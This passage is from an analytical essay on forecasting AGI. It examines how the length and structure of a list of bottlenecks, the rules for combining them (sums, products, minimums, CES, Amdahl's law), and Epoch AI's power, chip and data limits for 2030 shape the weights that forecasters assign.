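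Bakshi's criteria for keeping a constraint on the list are the most useful part of this work for a forecaster. A constraint must be necessary for any general intelligence, not just human intelligence. It must not follow from another entry, it must operate at a level of description that no other entry covers, and at least two independent fields must support it. These tests cut 30 candidates to 23, and Bakshi records what happened to the other seven. For example, Bakshi merged "disagreement" and "adversarial reasoning" into one entry and dropped "multi-agent coordination" because two other entries already covered it.

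Bakshi doesn't apply the tests very strictly. In the entries on curiosity and layered learning (building new knowledge on old), Bakshi calls it an open question whether general intelligence needs them, but the test of necessity is meant to settle that question. Bakshi fully analyzes only six of the 23 constraints and calls the rest candidates. The paper also doesn't estimate how hard each constraint is to overcome or when that might happen.

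A bigger difficulty is that one advance can meet two requirements even if they are different in theory. Bakshi argues that progress on one constraint doesn't carry over to others, and makes predictions to test this claim. One of them fails if scores for symbol grounding and causal reasoning have a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten model families.

Bakshi's main example, however, quickly became outdated. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, but the best entry in the 2025 competition on its successor scored only about 24%. Bakshi took this as a sign that success on one test doesn't carry over to a harder one. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on the successor, which shows how quickly an apparent barrier can fall, though it doesn't refute the general argument, since Bakshi expects benchmarks to saturate. Even a constraint that remains may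 not matter for a particular target. Lacking a body, for example, didn't prevent AI from solving a Millennium Prize problem.

Other theories list different numbers of bottlenecks. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists five gaps: keeping track of a changing situation, autonomy, self-monitoring, interaction with the environment, and adaptation. Continual learning is one of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, but it is relevant to two of these five gaps and to at least three of Bakshi's 23 constraints. If every entry counted equally, continual learning would get a weight of 10%, 40% or at least 13%, depending only on which list the forecaster used.

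The length of a list can also change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives every entry a 95% chance of being solved by some date and treats the entries as independent. The chance that all of them are solved by then is 77% for five entries, 60% for ten and 31% for 23. A longer list makes AGI look further away unless the forecaster raises the probability for each entry to account for the problem being divided more finely.

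### How the form of a list changes judgments

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the authors' experiment, published in 1978, on how people respond when a list omits something important. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

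Someone who noticed the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The last column shows what the result would have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
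| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the categories still listed. The group of 29, for instance, gave the battery a 43% share, compared with 26% from people who saw the full tree, although the group had no extra information about batteries. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also thought that starting failures were less likely overall.

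The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. But with the same branches missing, mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students. Expertise may therefore have helped, though the groups were small and the mechanics still moved less than half of the missing share.

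The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster with a full list puts the chance of binding first at 25% for power, 20% for chips, 15% for data, 25% for continual learning and 15% for something else. A colleague makes a shorter list without continual learning, so "something else" should rise to 40%. If the colleague corrects only as much as the students did, it rises to 19%. Dividing the remaining 81% among power, chips and data in proportion to their original chances then raises power from 25% to about 34%. Power would look more important only because the colleague left out continual learning.

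Dividing an item can also change how important it seems. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted 2012) reports that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree without splitting branches had only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose a more general explanation in *Support Theory*, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Unpacking" a description into its parts usually makes the event seem more likely. For example, death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" seems more likely than death from "natural causes", though they are the same thing. Unpacking the alternatives to an event usually makes the event seem less likely.

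People might take the extra detail as a hint from the experimenter. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equaled the last digit of that person's phone number. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski found no general tendency for unpacking a category to raise its judged probability, and when they unpacked a category into untypical examples, people judged it less likely. Adding "a shortage of helium" to a list of supply problems might therefore make supply problems as a whole seem less likely. Tversky and Koehler also found that the unpacking effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many times out of 100 something would happen may help, but it doesn't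 eliminate the effect, which still appeared in the car experiment that used this wording.

It is also unclear why people under-correct for missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examine three explanations: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which causes belong in which branch, or they assume the tree includes everything that matters. That assumption could be a particular problem for AI forecasts, because readers may trust a well-known laboratory or institute not to leave out anything important.

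### Building and checking the list

These experiments and the problems with the three kinds of list suggest some practical tests. The items should be at the same level of description. If a shortage affects the target only through another item, it belongs under that item. Power and chips can go under compute, or the forecaster can list them separately and drop compute, but a list of all three counts the same shortage twice.

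To find overlaps, the forecaster can imagine that one item is solved and check whether any others shrink. Perfect image perception, for example, would shrink at least three of the gaps in GPT-5's scores. Estimating an item both as a whole and in parts also helps. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that compute will be the first thing to hold up progress, but then gives 12% to chips, 10% to power and 8% to money for compute, the parts add up to 30% and at least one of the figures has to change.

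Every list needs an item for "something else". The forecaster should weight the long list first, then shorten it and add the weight of each dropped item to "something else", because the order of these steps affects how much weight that item gets. The students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches that the others never saw. Removing those branches before weighting them would lose that information.

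Finally, the forecaster should record why each candidate bottleneck was included or excluded. The log below does this for the earlier target, an AI system that can complete six-month software projects by the end of 2032.

| Candidate | Where it came from | Decision | Reason, and what would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering decisions for months | Definition | Keep | Later work depends on early choices |
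| Planning over months | Theory | Keep | A system could remember everything and still plan badly; merge with memory if better memory also fixes planning |
| Examples of long projects | Inputs | Keep | Developers may need them for training |
| Compute | Inputs | Keep | Covers training, experiments and running the system |
| Power | Inputs | Place under compute | It matters here only by limiting how many chips can run |
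| Rhythm and music | Definition | Exclude | Ordinary software projects don't need them |
| Having a body | Theory | Exclude | Reconsider if the projects include building hardware |
| Something else | Fault-tree experiments | Keep | Takes the weight of any item dropped later, unless the target doesn't need it |

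## How do weights depend on the way bottlenecks combine?

To weight bottlenecks, a forecaster needs to know how scarce each one is and also needs a combination rule, a formula that turns the state of several bottlenecks into one level or speed of progress. The same shortage can carry a tenth of the weight under one rule and nearly all of it under another.

### Sums, products and minimums

When inputs are added together, more of one makes up for less of another. A laboratory that rents 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Texas and 100 in Norway has 400 in total, and another 50 megawatts in either place would raise that total by the same amount.

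When bottlenecks combine as a minimum, the scarcest input sets the level and a surplus of any other input is useless. If the laboratory owns enough chips to use 400 megawatts but can get only 250, it can run five-eighths of its chips. More chips would not help, but more power would, up to 400 megawatts. Beyond that, chips would be the limit.

A product falls between the two. Raising any factor by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, whatever the other factors are. The chance of meeting several independent conditions is a product, as in the invented forecast that gave 80% to power, 70% to data and 50% to continual learning. Raising any one of these by a tenth takes the overall chance from 28% to 30.8%. Raising one by ten percentage points instead takes it to 31.5% for power, 32% for data or 33.6% for continual learning. So even after choosing a rule, a forecaster has to say whether a weight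 is per percent or per unit.

### One formula for all three

Economists have a formula that includes all three rules as special cases. It is called the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Y is the level of progress, each x is the level of one input, and the a's are fixed coefficients that add up to 1. ρ (rho) determines how easily the inputs replace one another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). If the elasticity is 2 and the price of one input rises 1% relative to another, a buyer who wants the most output for the money will use about 2% less of the first input relative to the second.

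An input's weight is the percentage by which Y rises when that input rises by 1%. To find it, take the derivative of Y with respect to xᵢ, which is aᵢxᵢ^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ), and multiply by xᵢ/Y to turn it into percentages. The result is

weight of input i = aᵢxᵢ^ρ / (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …).

These weights add up to 100%, so each input's weight is also its share of the gain when all inputs grow by the same small percentage.

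Suppose there are two inputs with equal coefficients, one at level 1 and the other at level 10.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Rule | Y | Weight of the scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Arithmetic mean (a sum) | 5.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Between a sum and a product | 4.3 | 24% |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | Geometric mean (a product) | 3.2 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 91% |
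| Approaching −∞ | 0 | Minimum | 1 | 100% |

The minimum appears at the lowest values of ρ because a very negative power makes small numbers count for far more than large ones. At ρ = −10, for instance, the scarce input contributes ten billion times as much to the sum as the plentiful one.

The coefficients are equal in every row, so a forecaster who reported them as the weights would give 50% each time, which is correct only for the product. In a sum, the scarce input's weight is 9% because a unit of either input adds the same amount, but 1% of the scarce input is a tenth as many units as 1% of the plentiful one.

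Weights can also change as a shortage eases. If the scarce input rises from 1 to 5, its weight under the harmonic mean falls from 91% to 67%, while under the sum it rises from 9% to 33%. A weight therefore describes the effect of the next small improvement, not a large one. A forecaster who applied the harmonic mean's initial 91% weight to the whole fivefold increase would expect Y to rise more than fourfold, but Y would rise about 3.7-fold.

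The levels also have to be on a common scale. A level of ten could mean ten thousand chips or ten gigawatts, and switching from gigawatts to megawatts would multiply one level by a thousand. This doesn't change the weights if the bottlenecks combine as a product, but under any other rule the forecaster has to adjust the coefficients to match, or the weights will depend on the choice of units.

### GPT-5 under different rules

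The choice of rule strongly affects measures of how close AI is to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten abilities and take the arithmetic mean, so excellent mathematics can make up for a complete lack of long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with such a gap isn't general, and recalculates the scores with means that penalize low scores more. The exponent in these means plays the same role as ρ.

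| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (ρ = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (ρ = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Combined measure | 7 | 24 |

The combined measure averages the score over exponents from −1 to 1. The forecaster doesn't have to pick one rule, but still has to choose the range. Starting the range at 0 would give GPT-5 a much higher score, and starting it below −1 would give it a lower one.

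GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories causes most of the fall. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of a full score, and GPT-5's 16 depends on that floor. With a floor of 1% instead, the same ability scores would give a geometric mean of about 39 and a harmonic mean of about 8.5. This sensitivity is awkward because the memory score is itself open to dispute. A disagreement of one point in a hundred on one ability barely changes the arithmetic mean but can more than double the geometric or harmonic mean.

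Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30 for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, while the geometric mean, calculated from the ten ability scores, rises from about 16 to about 54. If the same 30 points went to speed, GPT-5's next weakest ability, the arithmetic mean would again rise by three points, but the geometric mean would reach only about 17. Memory storage and speed therefore have equal weight per point under the arithmetic mean but very unequal weights under the geometric mean.

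The way a list is divided matters even more under strict rules for combining scores, because splitting abilities finely enough will probably produce a zero somewhere. On-the-spot reasoning has five parts, and GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, adapting to changed rules, which counts for a tenth of the ability. The usual weighted average for reasoning is 70, but a weighted geometric mean is 19 and an unweighted one is about 5.

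In support of the combined measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's score of 24 on it was closer than its 58 to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. That comparison is now out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra has nearly solved the puzzles, but a system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would still get a little under 40 on the combined measure. The match in 2025 was probably a coincidence, so it is not much of a reason to prefer one rule. The better reason to prefer a rule is that it suits the target. If the target is an AI that can hold an office job for a year, a strict rule is appropriate, because brilliant mathematics can't make up for forgetting every client. If the target is a proof of a famous conjecture, a strict rule over all ten abilities would be absurd, because hearing and rhythm would count as much as anything else.

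### Amdahl's law

Computer designers ran into a similar problem when they sped up only part of a program. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the unimproved part limits the gain. If a fraction p of the running time becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. When 90% of the work goes ten times faster, the program as a whole speeds up 5.3 times. At a hundred times faster the figure is 9.2, and even an infinite speedup of that 90% can't bring it above ten.

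AI research can work the same way. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code, 30 running experiments and 10 deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding 20 times faster, those 60 days shrink to three and the project takes 43 days, so it goes 2.3 times as fast. Instant coding would save only three more days. Experiments still take 30 days, but that is now 70% of the project's time instead of 30%. A forecaster who kept the weight on experiments at 30% would badly overestimate the value of further improvements in coding.

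Amdahl's law is the CES formula with ρ = −1, where each step's speed is an input whose coefficient is the step's share of the original time. The elasticity of substitution is therefore 0.5 if the steps follow one another and the project stays the same. But these conditions may not hold. Researchers can write code for the next experiment while the current one runs, and a laboratory that can produce code with very little effort may choose projects that need more code and fewer experiments. Inputs could then be easier to substitute for one another in research as a whole than in any single project.

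### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. A weak link is a task that production can't do without, however well everything else goes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) cites the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chipmakers depend on. Jones also uses weak links to explain why there are more radiologists today, on higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating one part of a job can make the rest more valuable.

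*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this into a model of growth. Within any one task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so their contributions add up. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution is only 0.3. Machines can therefore take over task after task while the remaining human tasks still hold back output.

The model shows what happens if AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. When ρ is negative, an infinite input raised to the power ρ is zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum and the others set the level of output. In the earlier two-input example at ρ = −1, making the plentiful input infinite raises output by just 10%, from 1.8 to 2. Making the scarce one infinite raises it elevenfold, to 20. If s is the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity, output grows by a factor of

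(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and to half of all human work, which is about a third of the economy.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after infinite automation of software | Output after infinite automation of half of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
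| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The forecast depends heavily on the rule for combining bottlenecks. We can infer almost nothing about economic growth from a prediction that AI will soon write all the world's software unless we also have an elasticity of substitution.

The share of income that goes to computers is some evidence for a low elasticity. In a competitive market, an input's share of income equals its weight in the CES formula. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen sharply as chips improved. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. This fall is consistent with a negative ρ, which makes an input's weight shrink as the input becomes abundant. But the figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the recent boom in spending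 on AI data centres.

Even when the elasticity is low, forecasts can differ widely depending on how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti run two simulations, both with an elasticity of 0.3. In one, automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

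The historical pace of automation is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks had already been automated, a step they call "heroic". On their main estimates, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

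Critics tend to accept the formula and dispute the inputs. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, largely because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Jones argues that growth can't speed up greatly until the vast majority of weak links are gone. If Jones is right, when AI can do most tasks matters less to an economic forecast than when it can do the last few, and the weights should go mainly to whatever makes those few hard.

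### When equal weights work

A forecaster who can't estimate weights might make them equal, which works surprisingly well for some kinds of prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares equally weighted sums with human judgment and with regression, the standard way to fit weights to past data. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome, where 1 is perfect.

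| Prediction | Human judges, on average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois psychology students' grades, with student judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three cases and the fitted weights in two. One reason is that fitted weights are unreliable in small samples. Dawes says a regression may need 15 to 20 observations for each predictor before it does better than equal weights. Costa found only seven AI systems with public figures for both training compute and METR's time horizon, which by that standard is too few to fit even one weight.

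The other reason is that getting the weights in a sum somewhat wrong changes the ranking of cases very little, as long as each predictor counts in the right direction. For example, if X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed.

Dawes says this requires predictors on a standard scale, since adding raw exam scores to grade averages would be meaningless. Higher values of each predictor must also go with higher values of the outcome, and that relationship must not depend on the other predictors. The last condition fails if progress is the minimum of what each input allows, because more chips then help only if there is spare power to run them.

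Even so, a sum can sometimes approximate another rule. In one experiment that Dawes cites, the true formula multiplied the predictors in pairs, and an equally weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the right answers. A sum approximates a minimum less well, especially when there are many inputs. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the correlation between their sum and their minimum is 0.87 for two inputs but only 0.50 for ten.

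Those correlations concern the ranking of many cases, while a forecaster of AI progress usually has one case and wants to know what would change it. Suppose one laboratory has enough power for five units of work and enough chips for five, and another has power for one and chips for nine. An equally weighted sum rates them equally, but under a minimum, where the scarcer input limits output, the first can do five times as much work. The sum also implies that the second laboratory would gain as much from another unit of chips as from another unit of power, but the extra chips would sit idle without more power. Equal weights are a sensible default for combining several rough indicators of the same thing, such as five benchmarks of coding skill, but a poor one for inputs that only work together.

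### Can bottlenecks make up for one another?

A dispute about the singularity hypothesis depends largely on how bottlenecks combine. The hypothesis is that AI will improve itself so quickly that it soon becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt this: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, resources and physical laws impose limits, and intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

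Thorstad argues that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's processes can speed up and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law if those processes take up nine-tenths of the running time. If the other tenth of the processes takes up half the running time, the algorithm can at most double its speed.

The same passage uses two other rules. Thorstad says that an algorithm can run no faster than its slowest component, which is a minimum rule, and suggests an analogy with the O-ring model of economic development, which multiplies factors together. In an ordinary product, one stuck factor doesn't stop growth, since doubling any other factor still doubles the result. Output has a ceiling in the O-ring model only because each factor measures how well someone does a task and can't exceed 100%. The choice of rule matters because Thorstad's conclusion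 shifts from one bottleneck being "enough to slow growth" to one being enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. With an elasticity of 1 or more, a fixed input can slow growth without setting a ceiling.

A commenter on Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea of "independent bottlenecks". "Independent" here means that one input can't replace another, not that shortages tend to occur separately. The commenter argues that developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use compute to generate more. If algorithms stop improving, developers can add data and compute. The commenter accepts that bottlenecks may exist but doesn't think they rule out rapid progress.

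Substitution weakens the argument, but it may move a bottleneck without removing it. Suppose that training needs equal amounts of compute and data, and a laboratory has ten units of compute and two of data. With no substitution, it can use only two units of each, and data has all the weight. If each unit of compute can instead produce one unit of data, the laboratory can use four units of compute to make data and train on the remaining six, which triples its output from two to six. An extra unit of compute and an extra unit of data now raise output equally. But 1% of ten units is five times as much as 1% of two, so compute's weight rises from zero to 83%.

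Most of the substitutes that the commenter suggests also use compute, and Thorstad's best reply concerns compute. More hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating a lot of energy, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The bottleneck argument holds if even one essential input can't be replaced quickly. Better algorithms could still reduce the need for hardware, so the disagreement is about how far they can do so without more experiments. Existing estimates for AI research differ on whether labour and compute are substitutes at all.

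Thorstad's more general reply is that the burden of proof falls on defenders of a singularity. The five reasons are meant to show that they need strong evidence, which Thorstad thinks they haven't supplied, and not that a singularity is impossible. Another commenter on Harris's summary counters that standard economic models predict explosive growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can replace most human work and its output can pay for more AI workers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers Thorstad some support. It finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though it also describes faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches that point.

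The burden-of-proof reply works against someone who is confident that a singularity is coming. A forecaster can't use it to decide whether the hypothesis has a 1% or a 20% chance, and counting the five reasons doesn't help, because they overlap. Thorstad's case for hardware bottlenecks relies on the same physical constraints that appear as a separate reason. To get a number, the forecaster would have to group the inputs that can replace one another, estimate how well they do so, and then work out which group would run short first. In the example with ten units of compute and two of data, the forecaster would need to find out how much usable data a unit of compute can produce. If it produced only a tenth of a unit, output would rise from two to about 2.7 instead of six, and data would still be the main bottleneck.

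## Can limits on power, chips and data be ranked on one scale?

A forecaster who takes the minimum of several inputs needs a common unit for them, because eight gigawatts can't be compared directly with 400 trillion words. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* used the size of a training run as that unit. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow in 2030: power, chips, data and latency (unavoidable delays inside the computation). The lowest of the four estimates set the overall limit.

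Epoch AI estimated a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. Unlike most lists of bottlenecks, this one is weighted, and enough time has passed to compare parts of it with what has happened.

### Turning gigawatts and words into FLOP

For power, the conversion is a multiplication:

size of run = power × useful operations per joule × running time.

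Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needed 27 megawatts for 72 days. That is about 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule (one watt for one second). Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030 and less precise arithmetic to double that gain, for a total of 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. It also expected runs to last three times as long, or about 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds. Six gigawatts would then allow 6 × 10⁹ watts × 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule × 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

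To estimate how much power one developer could get, Epoch AI started with the capacity of all US data centres, about 40 gigawatts. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

This estimate is fragile because it comes from a subtraction. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 12 gigawatts would be left for AI, and at 20% there would be about 61. Epoch AI therefore gives a wide range for a single run, from 2 to 45 gigawatts. A run near the top of that range would have to be spread over several sites, since Epoch AI expected a single campus to have 1 to 5 gigawatts.

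Epoch AI measured chip supply in H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and estimated that one training run could use the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million of them by 2030. The main constraints were packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which ran short in 2026.

Data works differently because a bigger dataset also justifies a bigger model. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A dataset of D tokens therefore supports a run of 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3D², FLOP. Doubling the data quadruples the largest possible run, while doubling the power only doubles it. Epoch AI's estimate of the usable data ran from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a fifty-fold range that becomes at least 2,500-fold in FLOP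 when squared. This is partly why data looks like the most uncertain of the four limits.

Latency is the least familiar limit. A model trains on data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one, so the next batch has to wait for the adjusted parameters. Within a batch, each layer of the model has to wait for the layer before it. More chips can handle more examples at once, but they can't remove these waits. Bigger batches mean fewer waits, but beyond a certain size the extra examples barely improve each adjustment. Epoch AI estimated that signals in a huge cluster would need about 400 millionths of a second per layer for each batch. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest run that could finish in nine months would be about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range in the table also allows for batches that grow with the model.

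| Limit in 2030 | Lowest estimate (FLOP) | Highest estimate (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 50 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³² | 3,300 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10³² | 33 |

The ranges overlap a lot. Power has the lowest range overall, but data would limit progress first in a pessimistic case for data and an average case for power.

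### Limits that rise and fall together

Because of this overlap, the ranking depends on whether the limits tend to be tight at the same time. Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew many combinations of assumptions, some of them correlated. For example, it set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest in power too.

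The table gives a rough estimate, based on the published ranges, of the chance that each limit turns out to be the lowest, with and without a correlation of 0.5 between the power and chip limits. The calculation treats each range as the 80% interval of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Limit | All four independent | Power and chips correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 59% | 63% |
| Chips | 23% | 17% |
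| Data | 17% | 19% |
| Latency | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Chips fall from second place to third, although the supply of chips hasn't changed. When the chip and power limits move together, a shortage of chips usually comes with a shortage of power, and power is then often the tighter limit. Data has no such link, so a data shortage can still occur alone. These percentages are only illustrative, because Epoch AI applied its correlation to growth rates and not to the final limits. But they are weights, because they give each limit's chance of binding first, which the ranges alone don't provide.

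Two correlations in Epoch AI's simulation appear to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI set the correlation between the length of training runs and growth in power at +0.5 because it expects developers to train for longer if power is scarce. That reason implies a negative correlation, since runs would be longer when power grows slowly. The correlation between run length and chip production has the same problem. If both correlations were negative, longer runs would partly make up for a shortage, and the ranges for power and chips would be narrower.

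The simulation also treats data as a separate limit, even though compute can be used to generate more data. Epoch AI estimated, very speculatively, that training on AI-generated data would double the compute a run needs. If so, a shortage of human data could at worst halve the largest run, from 2 × 10²⁹ to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and much of the lower end of the data range would no longer matter.

### The forecast two years on

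Training runs have so far grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected. Growing fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would bring them to 8 × 10²⁶ two years later, and Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would now take about 3.8-fold growth a year. This growth so far supports the trend but is little help in ranking the four limits, because Epoch AI didn't expect any of them to stop growth this early.

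The figures for power are more informative.

| Measure | In the 2024 analysis | More recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity for AI | About 30 GW in the United States by 2030 | About 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 |
| Largest single campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 1.04 GW in November 2026; 2.26 GW planned for 2028 |
| Average power use of all US data centres in 2030 | About 46 GW, from Goldman Sachs | About 74 GW, from Berkeley Lab |
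| Yearly gain in chips' energy efficiency | 28% | 40% for leading chips |

The two 30-gigawatt figures in the first row cover different areas. Epoch AI's 2024 projection was for US capacity, while its later estimate covers chips sold worldwide. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025. If the same share applies to power, the United States had about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even at the growth rate of about 47% a year implied by the 2024 projection, US capacity would pass 30 gigawatts during 2026, four years earlier than projected.

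That conclusion depends on what counts as AI power. The worldwide estimate multiplies the rated power of every chip sold by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment. It assumes that all the chips run at full power at the same time, so actual use is lower. Uptime Intelligence projected that generative AI would draw only 5 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2025, not counting cooling. A study that Epoch AI worked on, reported by Modern Power Systems earlier in 2025, put US capacity for AI at around 5 gigawatts, which is hard to reconcile with 22 gigawatts a few months later. If that lower US figure was right, the 2024 projection was roughly on course.

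A count of sites supports the higher figure. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, mostly in the United States, whose computing equipment alone accounts for a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, for a total of about 19 to 24 gigawatts. The list isn't complete, so the US total is probably already close to 30 gigawatts or above it.

Single sites have also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. That already reaches the bottom of the range Epoch AI had forecast for 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That pace may not last. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, will have about 2,263 megawatts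 in the second quarter of 2028, so the record would take about a year and a half to double, although a project that hasn't yet broken ground could still overtake Fairwater.

The Berkeley Lab figure comes from Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They expect US data centres of all kinds to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 74 gigawatts, with a range of about 59 to 96 gigawatts. They work from expected shipments of computing equipment and don't model changes in the availability of grid power, so their forecast is of the electricity the equipment would need, which may exceed what it can get.

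Chips have not held back the trend either. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If the largest developer gets a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received roughly 15 million by late 2025. That total would reach 100 million by the end of 2030 if it grew about 46% a year, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing much faster.

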